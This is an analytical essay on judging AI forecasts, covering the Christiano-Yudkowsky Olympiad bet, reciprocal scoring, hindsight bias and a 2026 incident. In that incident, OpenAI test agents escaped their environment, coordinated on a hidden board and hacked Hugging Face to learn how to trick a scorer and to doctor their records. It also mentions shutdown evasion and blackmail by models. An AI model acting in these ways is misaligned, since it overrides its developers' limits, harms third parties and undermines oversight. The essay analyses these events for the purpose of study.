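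Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely if Christiano was right than if he was, such as the global economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but saw that he could hardly win such a bet until just before the end. They also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no "clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days".

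Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on a bet about whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. They staked credibility instead of money. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's would double, because 16% is twice 8%. If it didn't, Christiano's relative credibility would rise by about a tenth (92% divided by 84%). Christiano later decided that observers needn't follow this formula, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question for long.

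In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano conceded. If the breakthrough had come a few months later, the two could have disagreed about who won, because the terms were ambiguous. Christiano explained in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* that Yudkowsky had spoken of AI having the ability by the end of 2025, whereas he himself had meant an AI built before that summer's contest.

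Neither forecast was good:

| Forecaster | Chance of gold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Median expert in the 2022 tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |
| A commenter on the bet | 30% | 0.49 |

The commenter, who did best, gave no theory of takeoff, only an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem by 2025. That forecast held up, because the hardest problem was the one both systems failed to solve.

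The medal was also a noisy measure of ability. A former contestant who had served on the jury of a harder competition commented that specialised software might have solved five problems on the 2015 exam, for 35 points, without anything like general mathematical talent. The 2025 exam, by contrast, could have missed real progress because it had almost no problems of intermediate difficulty. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved.

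Before the result, Christiano said that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, but he thought it would reveal little about the reasons for the disagreement. He expected steady progress in crowded, lucrative fields, and theorem proving was neither crowded nor lucrative. It also had hardly any trend to extrapolate. After the result, one reader said they had lost track of what the underlying disagreement had been.

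The result looks even less significant once likely losses are counted. A win for Yudkowsky doubles the odds favoring his view over Christiano's, but on his own numbers he would lose such a bet 84% of the time. If he is right about the probabilities, those odds would grow by an average of only 0.05 doublings per bet. At that rate, it would take about 127 independent bets of this kind to move an observer from 10% to 90% confidence in his view, and he and Christiano managed to agree on only one.

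Christiano lost the bet defending gradual change, but it was not about whether AI would lead to catastrophe. His warning of November 2026 shows that he fears a takeover too.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

When no event will test a forecast for decades, researchers can score forecasters on how well they predict other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing people with strong forecasting records into two groups that don't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. The organisers can therefore pay forecasters within days, even for a question about 2100.

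The idea is that if the other group is skilled and hard-working, the best guess at its answer is one's own best guess at the truth. Karger and colleagues express this in a model where each forecaster's payoff is:

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)² − C(e)

Here f is the person's forecast, θ is the truth and m is the average of everyone's forecasts. The weight α measures how much the person cares about being right, π measures the prize for matching the others, and C(e) is the cost of making an effort e. The forecast that maximises the payoff is a weighted average:

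f = [α × E(θ) + π × E(m)] / (α + π)

E stands for what the person expects. If everyone's information is noisy but unbiased, the person expects the others to reach the truth too, so E(m) equals E(θ) and the person does best by answering honestly.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching one another can also score well without doing any work. If asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, they could all answer zero and match perfectly. Karger and colleagues propose recruiting some people who will work hard regardless of the prize, and telling all the forecasters that these people are taking part. The others then have to work too if they want to match them.

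In a randomised experiment, 1,284 people recruited online were asked to forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. One group could win a prize for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw.

| What could win the prize | Median error on best guesses | Median error on the full range |
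|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 |

(Errors are in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so lower numbers are better. The full range includes people's high and low estimates as well as their best guesses.)

People who tried to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as people who tried to be right, though they did slightly worse on the full range (p = 0.03). The experiment was large and the researchers registered their main analysis in advance, so the result is fairly convincing for short-term questions, but less so for extinction. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the set-up was closer to proxy scoring, in which people try to match a trusted stand-in for the truth. The superforecasters were competing to be accurate about events less than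 a month away, and neither group would have that incentive on a question about 2100.

A second study used the full method in August 2020, when two teams of about a dozen elite forecasters predicted how many American lives each of 13 pandemic policies would save. The teams had no contact, but they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths, which anyone could check later. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but the United States had recorded nearly three times as many by the end of September. Two skilled groups can therefore agree closely about the effects of policies and still both misjudge the pandemic's death toll.

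The scoring rule can't detect an error that both groups share, and the model shows that it may even discourage people from correcting one. Suppose that everyone's information is too low by an amount b, and that one forecaster notices. That person expects the others to answer θ − b, so the forecast that pays best is:

f = θ − b × π / (α + π)

People who care nine times as much about the prize as about the truth will repeat 90% of the error. In an anonymous survey after the pandemic study, seven of 19 participants admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, although they put the average difference at only 15%.

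Forecasters have already made a widely shared error about AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold, for a Brier score of 0.95. A participant who privately put the chance at 60% would have scored far better, at 0.16. But under reciprocal scoring against the superforecasters, that participant would have earned more by answering 2.3%.

The form of a question can also mislead everybody at once. According to a commenter on the tournament's announcement, when the organisers surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the effect was probably smaller among experts and superforecasters, but nobody had measured it. If every group answers in percentages, agreement between them can't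 reveal the distortion.

In their report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues advise trusting these scores only where they have been shown to reduce noise or bias or to help predict objective results. They suggest asking for a reciprocal forecast alongside every long-range question, so that researchers can later compare the two kinds of accuracy. This is sensible, but for extinction, the comparison would have to rely on other questions.

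People could easily misuse such a score. In the tournament, participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. That doesn't necessarily make the lower estimates more credible, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, so participants with typical views may have predicted well just because their views were typical.

Agreement between groups means more when they are likely to make different mistakes. On AI, however, such groups mostly disagree, as the 2023 adversarial collaboration found. Someone who knew its concerned and sceptical participants well could have predicted each group's median perfectly without knowing which was closer to the truth.

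## When does a striking event confirm a scenario?

A dramatic event in the news can convince people more than any scorecard that a scenario is coming true. Whether it should convince them depends on how likely the event would have been if the scenario were wrong, and people judge that likelihood badly once they know what happened.

### How stories come to fit events

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. People who were told the British had won gave it 57%. Another group was told the Gurkhas had won, and they gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% among those who didn't know the result. The effect, which psychologists call hindsight bias, remained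 when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the result.

Knowing the outcome also affects how people remember their own predictions. Before Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. When later asked to recall their estimates, most students overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A person's claim to have expected an event is therefore weak evidence unless they wrote down the prediction beforehand.

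Vague wording makes a scenario easier to fit to events. In 1948, Bertram Forer gave 39 psychology students a personality test and, a week later, gave each of them what they thought was an individual assessment. They had all received the same text, taken largely from an astrology book, and they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Some of its sentences covered opposite cases, such as being sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. Similarly, a scenario in which "institutions struggle to keep up with AI" would fit almost any year. One way to check for the Forer effect is to remove the titles from several rival scenarios and ask readers which best describes the past 12 months. If they all seem to fit, the fit isn't evidence for any of them.

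For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over nearly two decades. The forecasts were clear enough to be proved wrong, and he asked many of the experts who had been wrong to explain themselves. Some said they had been almost right. For example, experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power could point out that the August 1991 coup nearly succeeded. Others said that only the timing was off, that an outside shock had made a sound forecast fail, or that they had made "the right mistake" by overestimating a danger.

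Any of these defences may be true. The State of AI Report's prediction about Taiwanese and South Korean chips, for example, did come true, but late. But Tetlock found that experts used the defences much more after failed forecasts than after successful ones. A grader who gives credit for near misses should also check which hits only narrowly came true.

### At least one incident

Many claims in AI scenarios say only that some kind of incident will happen, to some company, at some point. Such claims are easy to meet. If an incident has a 1% chance on each of 300 independent occasions, the chance of at least one is:

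1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95

Watching ten companies for 30 weeks gives 300 occasions for an incident. At least one incident would be 95% likely if the risk per occasion were 1% and practically certain if it were 5%, so seeing one hardly helps to tell these risks apart. Counting the incidents would help much more, since the expected number is three at 1% and 15 at 5%.

A prediction that an incident will occur can turn out false if it is worded strictly enough. The Manifold question *Will an AI system be known to have resisted shutdown* was whether, before the end of 2024, there would be good evidence of an AI system taking concrete steps to resist shutdown in the real world. It resolved "no".

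This arithmetic is relevant to the independent tracker of *AI 2027*. The consultant who runs it concludes that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. But the two kinds of prediction differ in form. The SWE-bench prediction requires a particular score on a single test by a set date, while a prediction of a security incident may be fulfilled by an incident at any company in any week.

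Suppose a scenario predicts an incident 24 months after publication, and four kinds of event would count as a match. If each kind occurs at random, on average once every 24 months, the first match will arrive after six months on average. The tracker would record the incident as far ahead of schedule, even though none of the four kinds was happening unusually often.

This objection doesn't apply to the tracker's best example. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, about a year before a fictional model does so in *AI 2027*. Thousands of discoveries by one model can't be luck. However, finding flaws is a capability, so the example shows a dangerous capability arriving early rather than a risk arriving before its capability. Some of the story's predictions about government, such as the merger of China's AI projects, have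 also run late. To show that risks are ahead, the tracker would need to compare rates, such as serious incidents per million hours of work by AI agents, with those implied by the story.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that AI models had escaped from an isolated environment where it was testing their hacking ability. They had then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse harmful tasks, to measure the most they could do. According to OpenAI's first account, the models were looking for the test's solutions.

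People with very different concerns found support in the event. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) recalled that safety researchers had predicted such incidents for years and that others had often dismissed them as alarmist. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, called the incident "the most bog-standard possible expectation" in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, took it as proof of a gap in American policy, which focused on testing models before release and largely ignored how companies use unreleased ones (*Helen Toner*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said it "proves a point we've long believed", that no single company can make AI safe by working in secret.

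The break-in supports Toner's claim most strongly, because one case is enough to show that a gap exists, and no rule required either company to tell the public or the government. It gives little support to Delangue's claim, since such a break-in is about as likely whether or not openness is the best route to safety. Alexander points out that opponents of open models could cite the same event, because nobody can enforce safeguards on a model that anyone can download.

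The economist Tyler Cowen drew three lessons from the attack in Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026). It came sooner and was more dramatic than he had expected, which was a reason to worry more. But an inferior Chinese model seemed to have defended Hugging Face well, and nobody appeared to have been harmed, which were reasons to worry less. Alexander disputes the lesson about the Chinese model, which he says analysed the attack only after it had succeeded. OpenAI, however, credits Hugging Face's staff and AI agents with detecting and stopping the activity.

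Alexander compares drawing the third lesson to learning you have cancer and taking comfort in having only a mild cough. Cowen is right in principle that a harmless outcome is evidence, but its strength depends on whether worried people had expected the first such attack to hurt anyone. If they gave a harmless first attack an 80% chance and relaxed people gave it 90%, learning that it was harmless would lower a reader's confidence in the worried view only from 20% to about 18%.

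### What the agents wanted

Most of these reactions came before anyone outside OpenAI had studied the agents' reasoning. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Greenblatt (2026) summarises in a post of the same title. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be separate had shared an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

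The agents had already found a general way to produce the answers. They wrongly believed the automatic scorer would fail them for cheating, so the most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked and then trick it. Other agents wanted particular solutions or access to shared computers. The agents tried to make their records look legitimate but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

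This changes what the event is evidence for. The numbers below are invented, but show how motive matters. They give the chance of AI agents breaking into another company by the end of 2026 under two views of AI risk:

| Event | Worried view | Sceptical view | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the worried view, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A break-in, motive unknown | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
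| A break-in to cheat on a test | 40% | 18% | 2.2 | 20% |
| A break-in to gain lasting power | 20% | 2% | 10 | 53% |

On these numbers, a reader who raised their estimate to 25% in July should have lowered it to 20% in August, but not to 10%. Someone who treated the attack as an AI's first attempt to seize power would have raised their estimate far too much.

Forecasts made before the event are rare, but in 2023 McCaslin and colleagues collected some on a related question, whether there would be a "deceptive AI warning shot" by 2030. Their concerned experts gave it a 66% chance, about twice the superforecasters' 32%. If it happened, the experts would have multiplied their estimates of extinction risk by 1.1 on average, and the superforecasters by 3.2. People learn little from an event they expected, so Alexander's lack of surprise and other people's alarm can both be reasonable.

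A report of surprise is also more credible than a claim to have foreseen everything, because hindsight bias tends to make people remember being less surprised than they were. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things that Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, had got badly wrong before the investigation. She says she had assumed that a few agents escaped separately and wanted to steal the answers. She hadn't expected the scale of the cooperation, the agents' willingness to fail their own tasks to help others, or their efforts to alter records.

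Cotra's conclusion is harder to assess. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, she writes, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a takeover, but nobody has defined a scale for measuring that distance. She also predicts that within six months, by about the end of February 2027, leading agents will probably be capable of keeping a hidden operation running inside an AI company. This prediction can be tested, at least in principle, but not just by waiting to see whether anyone discovers such an operation. A successful one would stay hidden, so finding none by then wouldn't settle the question. A grader would need a staged exercise in which agents try to hide and investigators try to find them.

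### The shutdown question, clause by clause

McCaslin and colleagues also wrote a question that seems to fit this event closely. An expert they interviewed had suggested "conflicts that cause you to shut down AI system" as a sign of danger. Their final question was whether, by 2050, AI developers will try to disable or destroy a system after it displays at least one of a list of "power-seeking behaviors".

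| Clause | What is known | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | July 2026 | Met |
| Developers act, by choice or because a regulator makes them | OpenAI announced the step itself | Met |
| They try to disable or destroy the system | OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" an internal research model | Met, since disabling is enough |
| They created the system, and it cost at least $5 million | OpenAI built it but gave no cost | Almost certainly met |
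| They act after the behaviour | The order is right, but OpenAI didn't state its reason | Met as worded |
| *Behaviour:* hacking | The agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack | Met |
| *Behaviour:* evading developers' limits, or spreading itself | They left the test environment, but there is no sign that a model copied itself elsewhere | Met, since evasion is enough |
| *Behaviour:* taking a large amount of computing power | Some sought access to shared computers | Unclear |
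| *Behaviour:* manipulating people into acting for it | One agent wrote a misleading description of a harmful code change | Unclear |
| *Behaviour:* entering the control system of infrastructure or a factory | Hugging Face's servers are "infrastructure" only in the software sense | Not met on an ordinary reading |
| *Behaviour:* controlling a bank account, crypto wallet or weapon | No reports of any | Not met |

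The question requires only one behaviour, so a literal reading gives a fairly clear "yes". The doubt comes from the label "power-seeking". The agents were trying to pass a test, and a reader who thinks the question is about AI that seeks power for its own sake will answer "no". A supporter of the takeover story can fairly reply that the theory always treated power as a means to other goals, including trivial ones. But if hacking for any purpose counts, a "yes" doesn't distinguish an AI trying to escape human control from one trying to pass a test.

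The wording of the public versions is also a problem. The title of Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* refers to a shutdown "due to" power-seeking, but the criteria use the word "after". OpenAI described the model as a research prototype that it never meant to release, so the company might have retired the model soon even without any power-seeking.

A grader who starts from the most famous event, here the Hugging Face attack, may overlook an earlier one that already met the criteria. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, a day before the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI described a different unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted to GitHub. OpenAI paused that model, which may or may not count as disabling it. Some of the listed behaviours appeared even earlier. OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown*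 (2025) records experiments in which OpenAI's o3 bypassed shutdown commands and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened engineers with blackmail. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the Hugging Face attack was new and asks why this event in particular got through to people.

Because the behaviours are so common, the answer depends mostly on whether a developer switches a model off. A "yes" is therefore partly good news, since a careless company that left the same model running would have produced a "no".

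Even an undisputed "yes" would settle little about extinction:

| | Chance of such a shutdown by 2050 | Extinction risk before | Extinction risk after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 38% | 0.25% | About 0.6% |
| Concerned experts | 54% | 17% | About 24% |

The last column multiplies each group's average risk by its average expected change. The experts' estimate would have fallen to about 10% if no shutdown had happened by 2050, so they expected to learn something whether or not one happened. The public thought a shutdown even more likely. Twelve forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 70% in October 2024 (*Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*), and traders on Manifold put it at 66% in May 2025.

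Neither group seems to have expected the event so soon. Spreading the experts' 54% evenly from mid-2023 to 2050 gives about 6% for the first three years, and doing the same with the superforecasters' 38% gives about 4%. An early "yes" is therefore stronger evidence that AI is moving quickly than that it will end in disaster.

### Explaining a warning away

People who doubt a scenario can fit events to their own story just as easily. *A big week for AI denialism*, by Casey Newton in Platformer, collects several examples. Some readers told him the attack was a marketing stunt to make OpenAI's models look powerful. Others said that software has no intentions, or that the models were only imitating hacker stories from their training data.

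The stunt theory fits the facts poorly. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before anyone had named OpenAI as its source, and outside investigators later examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work. The other two explanations could be true without changing the risk. If hacker stories in the training data cause AI agents to break into companies, agents will presumably do it again. An explanation should reduce someone's concern only if it gives a reason to think a repeat is less likely, or shows that the event was just as likely under the sceptical view as under the worried one.

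Better objections narrow the claim the event supports. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* stresses that OpenAI had deliberately turned off the safeguards, so the test measured the limit of what the models could do rather than their normal behaviour. Buck Shlegeris, whom Alexander quotes, warned people worried about AI not to cite the attack as proof that alignment training (teaching a model to behave as its developers intend) doesn't work. He suspected some of the models had received no such training.

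Both points limit what anyone can infer about AI products on sale, but neither supports the claim that developers can contain a dangerous model while testing it, because OpenAI intended to contain these models and failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their own models also hacked real systems during testing before release. With similar incidents at three companies, the failures are hard to attribute to one company's bad luck.

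Sceptics can also keep raising the standard of proof. According to *We have been warned*, they dismissed earlier experiments, in which models cheated at chess or threatened fictional executives, as contrived set-ups that showed what AI could do but not what it would do unprompted. At Hugging Face, agents did something harmful that their developers neither wanted nor expected. Sceptics can reasonably ask next for a case in which all the safeguards were on, but they should first admit that their previous demand has been met. Otherwise, "the safeguards were off" becomes an excuse, as "only the timing was off" was for Tetlock's experts. By contrast, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry's claims, accepted in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that there were many caveats and still called for a slowdown or a pause.

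Waiting for an exact match is a serious mistake when the evidence arrives in small pieces. If five independent warnings each favour a scenario by only 1.5 to 1, none justifies much alarm alone, but together they favour it by 7.6 to 1, which should raise a reader's probability for the scenario from 10% to 46%. A reader who dismissed each warning because some detail differed from the scenario would still be at 10%.

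Hindsight makes it harder to identify missed warnings. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. Judging whether its staff should have acted requires knowing how many similar signals led to nothing serious. But a company can also excuse a real failure by saying that the warning only looks obvious now. It could prevent both errors by logging each alarm when it comes in, with an estimated probability that it points to something serious.

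### What guards against fitting?

Fischhoff found that warning people about hindsight bias and urging them to try harder did little to reduce it. Procedures reduce it more, although most of the evidence comes from medicine rather than forecasting.

Fixing the criteria beforehand prevents people from deciding later what counts as success. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only two did. Other things changed too, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but it is unlikely that treatments suddenly got that much worse.

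Fixed criteria still need careful reading. OpenAI's own safety framework has a "critical" level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Newton thought the attack seemed to fit this description. It did involve unknown flaws, but in a few systems rather than demonstrably "many", and it is debatable whether those were critical and well defended. A number would have been better than "many", because the wording helps determine whether OpenAI must keep its commitment to halt development of such a model until it has suitable safeguards.

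Graders should also not know which story each answer would favour. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed 21 clinical trials in which some assessors knew which treatment the patients had received and others did not. On average, the assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36%, measured as an odds ratio. The raters who checked intelligence forecasts without seeing the original documents had similar protection. For an event as famous as the one at Hugging Face, an organiser could remove the names, place the description among a dozen less familiar incidents, and ask graders which ones meet the criteria.

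Judging a scenario also requires counting the predictions that failed. The psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues checked how journals reported 74 antidepressant trials registered with the American drug regulator. In the journals, 94% of the trials seemed to have succeeded, but by the regulator's analysis only 51% had. The record of AI predictions is similarly distorted when people repost warnings that came true and forget the rest. Alexander at least recorded one of his own misses, a guess that the unreleased model was GPT-6. A scenario's supporters should keep a public list of every incident they expect, with deadlines, and mark the ones that don't happen in time.

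Anyone judging whether an event confirms one scenario should give rival scenarios equal consideration. Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history and told some of them the correct diagnosis. Hindsight bias shrank when they had to write down a reason for each possible diagnosis before giving their probabilities. After an AI incident, supporters of each scenario could write down reasons to have expected it under their own scenario and under a rival's. They should also say how much a month without an incident would have counted against their view.

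Several graders of AI scenarios have relied on language models, which have no reputation to defend. But a model's grades can be biased by hindsight if its training data include the outcome. In 2024, Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa asked language models to make predictions from old documents, including predictions of companies' risks from past earnings calls. The models drew on knowledge of later events, and instructions to ignore that knowledge did not reliably prevent this. For a model trained in late 2026, the training data probably also include dozens of articles saying that the Hugging Face attack confirmed a prediction.

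It is safer to have a model whose training ended before the event interpret the scenario, and a different model establish what happened. Fischhoff's experiment also suggests a test for any AI grader. The organiser tells one copy of the model the true outcome and another copy a false outcome, then asks both how likely the scenario made each outcome. If the answers shift toward the outcome each copy was told, the model's grades are unreliable.
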